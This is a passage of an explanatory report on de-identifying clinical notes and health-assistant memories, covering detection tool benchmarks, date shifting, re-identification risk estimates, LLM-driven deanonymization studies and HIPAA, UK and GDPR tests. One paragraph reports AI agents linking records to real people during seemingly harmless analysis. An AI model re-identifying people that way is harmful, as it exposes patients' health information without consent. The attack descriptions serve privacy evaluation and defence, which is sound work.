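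The software first has to detect these details. Suppose it finds eight but misses the bus route and "Tomek", which isn't in its dictionary of names. It also flags "Parkinson", a common surname. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are identifiers, is 8 out of 9, or 89%. If nobody corrects the mistake, the note will read "No sign of [NAME]'s disease", and researchers won't know what the doctor ruled out.

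The next step is to remove or replace what the software found. The Network for Public Health Law (2020) explains that hospitals may substitute category names, random values or pseudonyms. After a person has corrected the three errors, the note might read:

> 3 September 2026. Laura Bennett (MRN 8820365), 52, drives a school bus in Ashby Mills. Lithium 0.9 on 1 September, up from 0.7 on 4 March. No sign of Parkinson's disease. Brother Peter has polycystic kidneys. Ms Bennett agreed to repeat the test. Call her on 555-0187.

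Realistic replacements, called surrogates, hide missed identifiers better than blanks do. If every surname but one has become "[NAME]", the remaining one is obviously real, but a reader can't easily pick out a missed surname among invented ones. Surrogates still don't protect Dana from a colleague who searches the files for "Wierzba".

The software moved every date back by 41 days, so the two lithium tests are still 181 days apart. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SHIELD* to release 1,381 notes from Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, they chose one shift of between 3 and 90 days and applied it to every date. They also replaced record numbers with surrogates of the same length and format.

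Date shifting moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so one overlooked reference can expose them all. If the software misses "the day after Thanksgiving" in a note now dated in October, a reader can work out the shift and correct every other date in the history.

It is also unclear whether shifted dates satisfy Safe Harbor. The rule allows random replacements but not derivatives of the real values, and a shifted date is arguably a derivative because it preserves exact intervals. Keeping only the year is legally safer, but it hides how quickly Dana's lithium rose from 0.7 to 0.9, because both readings are from 2026. A hospital that needs the intervals can ask an expert to assess the shifted dates instead of relying on Safe Harbor.

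Surrogates must also stay the same across a patient's whole history. Suppose Dana has agreed to share her assistant's five saved memories with the same researchers.

| Saved memory | After cleaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes lithium | Takes lithium | None |
| Goes by Dee | Goes by Laurie | The clinic's record doesn't contain the nickname |
| Hand tremor since January | Hand tremor since early December | A month without a day can only shift roughly |
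| Brother Tom has polycystic kidney disease | Brother Peter has polycystic kidney disease | "Tom" has to match "Tomek" in the note |
| Doesn't want Big Ray at the depot to know about the lithium | Doesn't want her supervisor to know about the lithium | No dictionary of names lists "Big Ray" |

If Tomek became Peter in the note and Alan in the memory, a researcher would count two brothers with an inherited kidney disease. To prevent this, the software needs a list that matches each real name and its variants to one surrogate. Anyone who obtains that list can recover the real names, so the clinic should store it separately or destroy it. HIPAA lets the clinic keep a code for re-identifying records, but the code must not be derived from information about the patient. A random number meets that condition, but a code computed from her record number generally doesn't.

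### Rules, trained taggers and language models

Rule-based tools find identifiers by looking for patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and checking words against dictionaries of names and places. Trained taggers are smaller language models that learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. General-purpose large language models can work from written instructions. A hospital can run some of these on its own computers, or use a more powerful hosted model if its contracts allow it.

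*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared several tools on nursing notes, discharge summaries and short queries, using the same scoring method. The notes and summaries came from one Boston hospital and contained invented identifiers. A language model wrote the queries in the style of clinicians' searches.

| Tool | Recall, nursing notes | Precision, nursing notes | Recall, discharge summaries | Recall, short queries |
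|---|---|---|---|---|
| deid (rules and dictionaries) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| Philter (rules and dictionaries) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained tagger) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter (trained model) | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Local language model with patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.6% |
| The same with a trained tagger | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 99.7% |

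The last two rows show Burkin's own software, which uses a model small enough to run on one graphics card. Combining detectors raised recall because they missed different identifiers, but it also flagged more ordinary words as identifiers. The combination missed 10 of the 889 identifiers in the nursing notes. The older tool deid missed 24, but Burkin could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. Deid also had an advantage because its developers had built it on those notes.

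Some of the differences come from how Burkin built and scored the test. Most of the identifiers Stanford/Penn missed in the discharge summaries were names that Burkin had generated to fill blanks of unknown type. The tool found over 99% of the other identifiers. Burkin counted an identifier as found if a tool removed any part of it, so changing "Dana Wierzba" to "[NAME] Wierzba" would get full credit. Philter removed at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers in the discharge summaries but removed only 83.3% of their characters.

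The results got worse when Burkin asked the language model to review the identifiers it had found. The model rejected about a quarter of the real ones.

### Why results don't carry over to a new hospital

Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023) tested six tools on six collections of notes in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*. RoBERTa, a tagger trained on a public set of hospital records, had the best overall score on the test portion of those records, but it found only 39% of the names in the Boston nursing notes, where two dictionary-based tools found 97%.

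This is a good warning against trusting a tool's published score, but it doesn't show that dictionary tools are better, because developers had built both of them on notes from that hospital. On a different set of discharge summaries, RoBERTa found 63% of the names, while the dictionary tools found 47% and 39%.

The 39% figure also has weaknesses. The test contained only 228 words that were part of a name. Of these, 138 belonged to clinicians, whose names may stay under Safe Harbor, and only 22 were patients' names or initials. The miss rate Moore and colleagues report for RoBERTa in another table would mean more missed names than the notes contain, so one of the two figures must be wrong. A smaller model with the same training found 30%, and its figures are consistent, so the general finding probably holds.

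De-identification tools can also protect some patients less well than others, depending on the style of their names and contact details. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a small tagger that found 99% of American-style identifiers. When they substituted names, addresses and phone numbers in the style of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers, recall fell to between 75% and 83%.

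Retraining the tagger on a wider mix of identifiers raised its recall above 99% for all five groups. The training and test identifiers came from the same name-generating software, which probably made the test easier than real notes would be. Llama 70B, a much larger model, found 95% to 97% of identifiers without retraining, but it removed more ordinary text. It also took over three and a half hours to process 100 notes, while the small tagger took 67 seconds.

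Hosted models have done well, but not on every kind of identifier. Posada and colleagues tested four large models on their Stanford notes, and none found more than 66% of the locations. They then trained a small model that a hospital could run itself, using labels produced by one of the four, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average recall across nine kinds of identifier was 90% for Gemini and 81% for the small model. The small model found 79% of hospital names at Stanford but only 39% in a public collection from elsewhere.

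Hospital names are hard to remove because local staff rarely write them in full. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, using 100 notes about children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. They first gave hosted language models a standard prompt that described the 18 HIPAA identifiers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% of the identifiers that human annotators had marked. Two purpose-built tools found 76% and 80%, though the researchers tested the 76% tool without the list of each patient's known details that it usually uses.

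Claude's 211 misses included 61 local terms, mostly building names and abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital. After the researchers added these kinds of terms to the prompt, Claude missed 13 local terms. The new prompt also made Claude remove more ordinary text, which the researchers partly corrected by adding examples of what to leave alone.

The models had also removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked, and these removals were at first counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be real identifiers. The annotators had overlooked building names, hospital abbreviations and codes for operating rooms. After the researchers added the missing labels to ten notes, the standard prompt's recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85%, while the tailored prompts still found 98% of the identifiers.

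These figures overstate how much another hospital would gain. Palacios and colleagues wrote the tailored prompts after studying errors in the same notes they used for testing, and relabelled the ten notes where the models and annotators disagreed most. The 49 reviewed items also included only 22 distinct terms. But the method is simple enough for another hospital to copy, by asking staff for the abbreviations, clinic codes and building names they use and adding them to the prompt. None of the 14 more complicated arrangements the researchers tried, such as having a second model audit the first, scored better overall than a single pass with a good prompt.

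### What removal does to the medicine

A tool can reach high recall by removing almost all the text. Philter removed 7.8% of the ordinary text in Burkin's nursing notes, compared with 0.2% for deid, but whether that difference matters depends on which words the tools removed.

*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested several de-identification tools. A physician and a computer scientist reviewed 500 items that each tool had wrongly removed. In referral letters to rheumatologists, between 14 and 89 of the 500 removals changed a clinical fact, such as a test result, medication or diagnosis, depending on the tool. In hospital discharge summaries, between 252 and 444 did. Physicians rated most of these changes as serious.

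The language model Llama 3.3 had the highest count in the referral letters, at 89, compared with 14 for a combination of two other tools. But Llama made far fewer wrong removals in total, about 2,400 compared with 29,600 for the combination. Multiplying these totals by the rates from the counts suggests that Llama damaged about 430 clinical facts and the combination about 830. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how many words a tool wrongly removes and what share of them matter.

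One form of differential privacy randomly replaces words in clinical notes with similar ones. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 102 real intensive care notes. Only a language model followed by random replacement kept leaks below 10% of identifiers, counting even part of a word as a leak. But at stronger noise settings, the text kept fewer than ten of the labelled links between a drug and a disorder, too few to train a model to recognise side effects. With one method, this happened even at an ε of 128, which is far too high for a useful privacy guarantee.

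### A patient with 2,000 identifiers

The notes in the Texas study contained about 53 identifiers each, so 38 similar notes on one patient would contain about 2,000. If a tool's recall is r and its errors are independent, it will miss 2,000 × (1 − r) of them on average, and the chance that it misses none is r²⁰⁰⁰.

| Recall | Identifiers missed, on average | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
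| 99% | 20 | About 2 in a billion |
| 99.9% | 2 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The best recall on Burkin's nursing notes, 98.9%, would leave about 22 identifiers. For a 95% chance of missing none, a tool would need a recall of about 99.997%, or one miss per 39,000 identifiers, and none of these tools comes close to that.

In practice, errors are not independent. A tool that doesn't recognise "Wierzba" in one note will probably miss it in others. More patients will therefore have histories with no leaks than the table shows, but those whose names the tool doesn't recognise may have dozens. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that three tools' scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by 5% to 25% as notes got longer, so results from short notes may not hold for long ones.

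The type of identifier a tool misses matters at least as much as the number it misses. If the tool misses one date, researchers learn that someone had a blood test on 12 October. Thousands of people did, so the date is useful only to someone who already knows when Dana had hers or who can use it to undo a date shift. If the tool misses "Wierzba" once, anyone can look up the name, and in a town of 20,000 it may belong to one family. Because all her notes carry the same code, that one miss links the surname to her entire history, including the lithium, and also points to her brother.

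Overall recall hides this difference because dates are so common, making up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes. At that rate, a history with 2,000 identifiers would contain 1,440 dates and 560 others. A tool that found 99.9% of the dates but only 96.7% of the others would still have an overall recall of 99%, and about 18 of the 20 identifiers it missed would be names, places and numbers. A supplier should therefore report recall for each type of identifier, with patients' names separate from clinicians'.

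A hospital can also reduce the most damaging errors with little effort. It already has each patient's name, address and record number on file, so software can search the cleaned notes for exact matches and block the release of any note that contains one. This won't catch misspellings or a brother's first name.

### Checking a sample by hand

Before releasing anything, people need to read a sample of the original notes and mark every identifier themselves, without seeing what the software found. Two people reviewed each of the Stanford notes, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. But the reviewers started from a language model's suggestions, which could make it easier to overlook identifiers the model missed. The Texas study suggests that it also helps to have someone recheck the software's apparent false alarms, in case the human readers missed a real identifier.

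The sample should contain enough identifiers, not just enough notes. If the software found all 300 patient surnames in a sample, its true recall for surnames is probably at least 99%, by the same calculation as for a leak test with no leaks. Showing recall of at least 99.9% would require about 3,000 surnames, all of them found. Burkin's discharge summaries had about 59 identifiers each, so 50 of them would contain nearly 3,000 identifiers of all kinds. His nursing notes averaged fewer than one each, so it would take about 4,400 of them to reach the same number. The surnames should also come from many different patients, because 300 mentions of "Smith" test little more than one mention does.

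Accuracy, the share of all words that a tool classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. In the Dutch notes, identifiers made up 0.83% of the words, so a program that removed nothing would be 99.2% accurate. Aghakasiri and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 had 99% accuracy but 83% recall. If a supplier advertises 99% accuracy, the reviewer should ask for the tool's recall.

Someone with medical training should then read the cleaned notes and count the clinical facts that the software removed or changed. The people who will use the data can judge which losses matter. A missing job title may be harmless in a study of kidney function but ruin one about occupational injuries.

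### How assistant memory differs from a medical record

None of these evaluations used real conversations with a health assistant or the memories saved from them. Burkin's short queries are probably the closest, and tools can rank very differently on such short text. Deid beat Stanford/Penn on nursing notes but found far fewer identifiers than Stanford/Penn in the queries. A language model wrote those queries. Real users' messages are likely to be messier, with misspelt names, no capital letters and half-finished sentences, so a company that de-identifies chats should test its tools on them.

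Conversations also name more people than clinical notes do. A clinic's note might say "brother has kidney disease", but Dana is more likely to type "Tomek just found out he's got what dad had". Safe Harbor covers identifiers of her relatives, employers and household members, but doesn't list friends, neighbours or former partners. If she mentions that her friend Marcus drove her to the psychiatric ward, the rule doesn't clearly require anyone to remove "Marcus", although his name could help a reader work out who she is. A company should remove the names of everyone the user mentions, except perhaps public figures.

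Nicknames are harder to remove because they may not match any record. A hospital can search for "Dana Wierzba" using her registration details, but an assistant's memory may refer to her only as Dee and to her supervisor only as Big Ray. A language model is more likely than a dictionary to identify these as people from context. It could use the rest of the account's history to connect each nickname to a person, but that means giving the model even more of her data.

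The largest difference between clinical text and stored memories is that memories must stay linked to a user's account, because the assistant can use a memory only if the company can tell whose it is. If the company replaces "Dana" with "the user" in all her memories but files them under her email address, the text reveals less to someone who sees only the text. The data is still not de-identified, because anyone with access to the account system can see whose memories they are.

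Removing identifiers is therefore mainly useful for copies that leave the account, such as those used for training or research, or sent to contractors who rate answers. The company has to clean the text and also strip the account number, device identifiers and IP address from each copy. If it keeps Dana's memories together, it should label them with a new random code, and use a different code for each recipient so that two recipients can't match codes to combine their copies.

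A reviewer should also ask what a company means by "de-identified". Safe Harbor binds hospitals and insurers, but a consumer company outside HIPAA may use the word more loosely, for example to mean that it deleted the account name. The definition also affects deletion, because OpenAI may keep deleted chats that it has already de-identified. If one of those chats still contains "Wierzba", Dana can no longer have the name deleted, because OpenAI has removed the link it would need to find the chat.

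## Estimating whether a person can still be recognised from the history

Suppose a tool removes every listed identifier from Dana's records. The records still describe a 52-year-old woman who drives a school bus, takes lithium, had two blood tests 181 days apart and has a brother with polycystic kidney disease. Each fact is true of many people, but very few people fit all of them. The order and spacing of events reduce the number of possible matches further. Many patients have had a tremor, a blood test and a change of dose, but few had them in the same order with the same gaps.

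An assistant with memory adds to its description of a person for as long as they use it. If doctors chose from only 1,000 diagnoses and every patient had five, there would be about 8 trillion possible combinations. Many patients share common combinations, such as high blood pressure with diabetes, so that figure exaggerates how different people are. But one or two unusual events can be enough to distinguish someone from those patients.

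### Counting the people who match

Under Safe Harbor, a hospital may release a patient's diagnosis, sex and birth year, along with the first three ZIP digits if enough people live in that area. In an area of 500,000 people, about 10 would be expected to have a disease that affects one person in 50,000. Multiplying that number by the share of people of the patient's sex and the share born in the same year gives the expected number of matches.

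| Detail in the record | How common it is | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the area | | 500,000 |
| Has the disease | 1 in 50,000 | 10 |
| Female | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| Birth year 1974 | 1 in 80 | 0.06 |
| Broke a hip in 2025 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00006 |

An expected 0.06 people means that about one in 16 such areas has a woman who fits the first four rows. If an attacker already knows a woman who fits, the expected number of others in her area is still about 0.06. The chance that there are no others is e^(−0.0625), or 94%, so the record is very probably hers. Including the hip fracture lowers the chance that anyone else matches to about 1 in 16,000.

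These calculations assume that the details are independent, which is often false in medicine. If the disease affects only women within a 20-year age range, all ten patients are women and each birth year has an average of half a patient. The chance that nobody else matches is then 61%. If the disease weakens bones so much that half of patients break a hip in a given year, the fracture halves the number of matches instead of dividing it by 1,000. Where counts from a patient register exist, they are better than multiplication.

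Dana's record is about as distinctive as that of someone with a rare disease. In an area of this size, about 3,125 women share her birth year. If one in 100 of them takes lithium, and one in 500 of those drives a school bus, the expected number of matches is again 0.06.

### Unique in the data or named by an attacker

Statisticians often describe this kind of risk with k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. Someone who knows a patient's quasi-identifiers and that she is in the data has at most a 1 in k chance of picking her record. A unique record has a k of 1. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, suppresses any count of fewer than 11 patients. *PrivMeSA* (2026) uses that threshold to test how much a medical AI system reveals when it queries outside models. The test compares the details in the system's messages with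 a register of 205,504 emergency patients, and treats someone as re-identifiable if ten or fewer patients match.

A high k doesn't always protect people. If all 11 women in a group have HIV, an attacker who knows Dana is one of them learns that she has it without working out which record is hers. The measure also requires someone to decide in advance which details an attacker could know. That is feasible for a table with eight columns, but in a chat history almost any sentence could contain such a detail.

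A record that is unique in a dataset can still be hard to link to a person. About 31 women in Dana's area share her birth year and take lithium, so a dataset covering 3% of residents would contain about one of them. That woman's record could easily be the only one of its kind in the dataset, but someone who guessed it was Dana's would have only about a 1 in 31 chance of being right. This protection disappears if the attacker knows Dana is in the dataset, for example because she mentioned joining the study.

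Attackers can use only the details they can check. A stranger may find a list of the area's school bus drivers, but not a list of people who take lithium. About six women match on age, sex and job, so the stranger's guess would be right about one time in six. A colleague might also know about Dana's brother. If one woman in 1,000 has a brother with this disease, the expected number of other matches is 0.006. The colleague can therefore recognise Dana without knowing about the lithium, and then read about it in her record. A risk estimate has to specify an attacker and count only the details that attacker could know.

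### Attacks before language models

In the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital data on Massachusetts state employees that included full birth dates, sex and five-digit ZIP codes. She bought the Cambridge voter list and looked for the governor, William Weld. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney later estimated that those three details single out 87% of Americans. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits her work with shaping Safe Harbor.

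Safe Harbor does stop that attack. In a ZIP code with 25,000 residents, an average of 0.4 people share a given sex and full birth date. If only the sex and birth year are known, in an area with 500,000 residents, the average is 3,125 people. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones has argued that the Weld case was less conclusive than it sounds, because the voter list covered only about half of the city's residents and newspapers had already reported the governor's collapse.

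Safe Harbor leaves the diagnoses in place. Loukides, Denny and Malin (2010) compared the diagnosis codes of about 2,800 patients at Vanderbilt University's medical centre with those of 1.2 million patients there. More than 96% of the smaller group had a combination of codes that no other patient shared. To identify these patients, an attacker would need a copy of the same codes with names attached. An insurer or a hospital employee might have one, but a stranger would not.

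News reports can supply some of the missing knowledge. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State that had no names or addresses but included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician. News stories about accidents and illnesses were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each. The data would not have met Safe Harbor because it contained five-digit ZIP codes. People whose injuries are reported in the news are also easier to identify than most.

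Two tests of Safe Harbor data gave very different results. In one, commissioned by the US health department, researchers tried to link about 15,000 hospital patients to a commercial marketing database and correctly named two, or 0.013%. In the other, according to the software consultancy IntuitionLabs, Sweeney correctly named 25% of participants in a small environmental health study that recorded details of their homes as well as their health. Safe Harbor doesn't limit those extra details, so two compliant datasets can carry very different risks.

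In 2011, Khaled El Emam, a de-identification researcher who has also founded companies in the field, and his colleagues reviewed the published attacks and found 14. On average, the attackers re-identified about a quarter of the records, and about a third in health data, though the uncertainty range for the health figure was 0% to 74%. Only two attacks targeted data de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those, the test that identified two patients in 15,000, involved health data.

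Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) challenged the idea that releasing only a sample protects people. They built a statistical model to estimate whether a record unique in a sample is also unique in the whole population. According to zachevans's blog post *Anonymous until it isn't*, the model scored between 0.84 and 0.97 across 210 populations, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers estimated that 15 demographic details would single out 99.98% of Americans. This is strong evidence against relying on sampling alone, but an attacker would still have to know all 15 details about a named person.

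### What language models can infer from notes

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a language model could partly undo Safe Harbor de-identification. They used the tool Philter to de-identify 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Then they trained a small model to guess six facts about each patient from the remaining text: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, type of insurance, and whether the patient lived in a poorer or richer area. They searched a patient database for everyone who matched the guesses and picked one person at random.

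At best, this attack named the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate of an attack that ignored the notes. The attacker could not tell which names were correct. The attack also assumes that someone already has a complete database of patients with these six facts.

Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% success rate to 278 million Americans in urban areas and conclude that Safe Harbor could expose more than 800,000 people. This calculation doesn't work because the rate seems to come from a search of thousands of patients, not a whole city. Their comparison rate of 0.0091% is what someone would get by picking a name at random from about 11,000 people. In a larger population, more people would match each set of guesses, so the success rate would fall.

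The results on boroughs are more persuasive. The model scored 0.83 on the original notes and 0.78 after de-identification, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the 0.78 may come from local names that Philter missed, but missed names can't explain why a model given only the diagnosis scored 0.59. Illness varies between neighbourhoods, so medical content reveals a little about where someone lives. The other results are less of a problem for Safe Harbor, because borough and month are the only two of the six facts that the rule removes. It allows a hospital to publish a patient's sex, for example, which the model guessed with 99.7% accuracy.

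*DIRI* (Morris, 2024) reports a much higher rate. A language model matched 9% of notes from Weill Cornell, another New York medical centre, to the right patient even after the best of three masking tools had processed them. As in the NYU experiment, the model matched notes to a known group of patients. Someone who finds a stray note on the internet would have more trouble identifying the patient, because they don't have a list of possible patients.

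### Identifying people from what they write

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could identify people starting with only their writing and a search engine. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. They removed the links and names, summarised what each person had written, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

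More text made users much easier to identify. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match two sets of film comments by the same Reddit user. When the attack was tuned so that 90% of its matches were right, it identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Persistent memory builds up this kind of overlap in symptoms and family events.

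For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. They removed the names and asked 15 AI set-ups to identify each person. The best five succeeded 47% to 48% of the time. Three models still identified 15% to 28% of the people with web search turned off, using only what they had learned in training. The six strongest set-ups with search were right 89% to 97% of the time when they rated their confidence as high. An attacker can therefore discard the doubtful answers, which weakens the argument that nobody could tell a correct match from a wrong one.

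Most patients would be harder to find than these people, who had chosen to promote themselves online. Wen and Li also tried the attack on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released after removing identifying details, and could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%). Scientists were easier to identify because they talked about published research. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific papers, and Lermen and colleagues named nine of 33. Nobody outside Anthropic had the true identities, so in all three cases the researchers had to judge for themselves what counted as a match.

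Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that AI agents sometimes linked records to real people during analysis that looked harmless. A researcher who uses an agent to look for drug side effects could therefore end up with a patient's name without asking for it.

None of the tests on people's own writing used health data, and nobody seems to have run one on the memories of a health assistant. Zaman and Hoque's risk scores for ChatGPT conversations don't fill this gap, because they are a model's estimates and not the results of trying to identify anyone. An attack on a long chat history would quite likely do better than one on a clinical note, because chats contain more of what people also post in public. For example, Dana's job and her brother's fundraising page for kidney research may be online, although her lithium use isn't.

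### Can a rich history be anonymous?

Jiang and colleagues argue that a clinical note can't be both useful and anonymous, because the medical content that makes it useful is tied to the patient's identity. They cite the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who wrote in 2009 that data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both".

El Emam and others who de-identify data professionally reply that HIPAA requires a very small risk of re-identification, not perfect anonymity. Most of the well-known attacks succeeded on data with full birth dates, five-digit ZIP codes or no serious protection. They argue that when a hospital makes the data less detailed and controls who receives it, the remaining risk can be lower than many risks patients already accept, such as a hospital employee looking up a neighbour's chart.

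The two sides mostly rely on evidence about different things. The Vanderbilt and Rocher studies measure how many people are unique in the data, which shows what an attacker who knew everything in the record could do, but not how often anyone knows that much. El Emam's review counts successful identifications, but only in published attacks, and a data broker who identified patients would have no reason to publish. The review's one reassuring result for health data came from a test on basic hospital data, not pages of free text, and predates language models by more than a decade.

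The critics seem to be right about long free-text histories posted openly, because no published test shows that the risk of re-identification is very small, and the cost of an attempt has fallen to a few dollars. The other side has the stronger argument about limited extracts that only vetted researchers can use, because a success rate of one in 294 matters much less when few people can try. Jiang and colleagues themselves recommend vetting researchers, auditing their access and matching the controls to the risk.

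The practical disagreement is over whether to call the resulting notes "de-identified". Once a hospital can do so, HIPAA no longer applies to the notes, and the hospital may sell them without the patient's consent. The argument that the risk of recognising a patient is very small depends partly on controls that HIPAA doesn't require for de-identified notes.

### Expert Determination

HIPAA's alternative to Safe Harbor requires an expert to determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS does not require the expert to have a particular degree and has not set a numerical threshold for "very small". It also acknowledges that data de-identified by either method still carries some risk of identification.

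HHS suggests that the expert consider how stable each detail is, who could look it up, and how few people share it. Dana's birth year never changes, and public records may show it. Her lithium level of 0.9 will be different at the next test, and no public source lists it, so it would do little to help a stranger identify her. Her own hospital, however, could identify her from it immediately. An expert can therefore leave lithium levels in data expected to go to a university, but might remove them if the recipient were a company that already holds identified laboratory results.

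This method can keep details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as the months of Dana's tests, and remove details that Safe Harbor would keep, such as her job. But Safe Harbor carries less legal risk for hospitals because it is set by law, according to *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018). An expert's opinion is easier to dispute. It can also become outdated, so one written before AI agents could search the web is worth reviewing.

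### The UK's motivated intruder

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends asking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify the patient from the history. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify her but has no prior knowledge of her. They can use the internet, libraries and public records, and can question people who might know more. The basic test doesn't assume that they have hacking skills or are willing to commit burglary.

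An organisation can test whether people can still be recognised by giving someone a sample of de-identified histories and a few days to try to name the patients. Language models let an intruder of ordinary skill do more than before, so a test without a search-enabled model now underestimates the risk. The tester should run the model on a system the hospital's contracts allow, because the histories may turn out to be identifiable.

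The test's weakness for health data is that it assumes no prior knowledge, while Dana's colleague already knows a lot about Dana. The regulator also tells organisations to consider people with personal knowledge, but that is much harder to simulate because the tester would need to know what Dana's friends know. One option is to ask consenting patients whether a relative or colleague could recognise them from their cleaned history.

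### The European test after EDPS v SRB

Under the GDPR, data is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely" to be used. The leading recent case is the EU Court of Justice's *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After Spain's Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The agency could still link each comment to its author, and the question was whether Deloitte had received personal data.

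The court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient but still personal for the sender. It also held that a person's opinions are by their nature information about that person, and that the agency had to tell people about Deloitte in any case.

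The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains how to apply this in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to a research institute that sets its own goals and will never return the data. The records are personal data for the institute only if the institute itself can identify the patients. If it were analysing the records on the hospital's behalf, they would remain personal data because the hospital can identify the patients. By the same reasoning, chats that an assistant's provider sends to contractors for rating remain personal data, even if no contractor could tell who wrote them.

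The chance of identification must be "insignificant", though it doesn't have to be zero. The draft offers three checks: that nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person from it. Data that passes all three is anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis. A long health history would usually fail the first check.

Several points in the draft are stricter than American practice. The EDPB includes partners, friends, colleagues, rogue employees and criminals among the people who might identify someone, and warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. A contract that forbids re-identification can only supplement technical protection, because the parties can change or ignore it. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. A single patient with a rare disease could therefore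 bring 10,000 records under the GDPR, even if the average risk is low, unless the hospital handles her record separately.

These rules could still change. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes that the consultation ran until 30 October. The European Commission has also proposed rewriting the GDPR's definition of personal data to reflect the SRB ruling. In February 2026 the EU's data protection bodies expressed "marked unease" about this, in the words of the National Law Review. In October the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

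### Coarser details and suppressed events

The simplest way to lower the risk is to make the details less precise. The table applies this to the woman with the rare disease, before the hip fracture.

| What the hospital releases | Expected other matches | Chance that nobody else matches | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year, area of 500,000 | 0.06 | 94% | |
| Ten-year age band | 0.6 | 54% | Effects that change within a decade |
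| Birth year, state of 10 million | 1.25 | 29% | Local causes, such as polluted water |
| Age band and state | 12.5 | Almost zero | Both of these |
| A disease group affecting 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 4% | The disease itself |

Coarsening two details works fairly well here, though coarsening only one is not enough. But adding the hip fracture would cut the expected matches from 12.5 to about 0.01. The hospital would have to coarsen or remove the fracture too, then do the same for each of the other unusual events. In the Vanderbilt study, the researchers would have had to suppress more than 99% of the three-digit diagnosis codes to prevent re-identification, which would leave almost nothing to study. Suppression also most affects people with rare diseases, who may have the most to gain from research.

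Releasing a shorter part of each history loses less useful information, if the research allows it. A study of lithium and kidney function needs a few years of test results and doses, but not Dana's job or the name her brother uses for his illness. Splitting a long history into pieces with different codes is less reliable than it sounds, because software can sometimes match the pieces. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments into two accounts with a year's gap between them, and their software rejoined about a third of the pairs, with 99% of its matches correct.

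Free text has no columns to coarsen, so it needs different treatment. Wen and Li tested several changes to 143 of their interviews, each of which at least one model had solved, and averaged the results over 12 attackers.

| Change to the text | Characters changed | People still identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
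| Identifying phrases removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Wen and Li trained a small model to find the identifying phrases, using records of earlier attacks that showed what the attackers had searched for. This approach seems promising for health histories, since it targets phrases such as "drives a school bus" that ordinary tools leave in place. False details worked about as well with fewer changes, but they are dangerous in medicine. A researcher who reads that Dana takes valproate instead of lithium will draw the wrong conclusion about her kidneys. Even the best of these changes left about a third of the people identifiable, in a sample of people chosen because they were easy to find.

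### Secure rooms and noisy statistics

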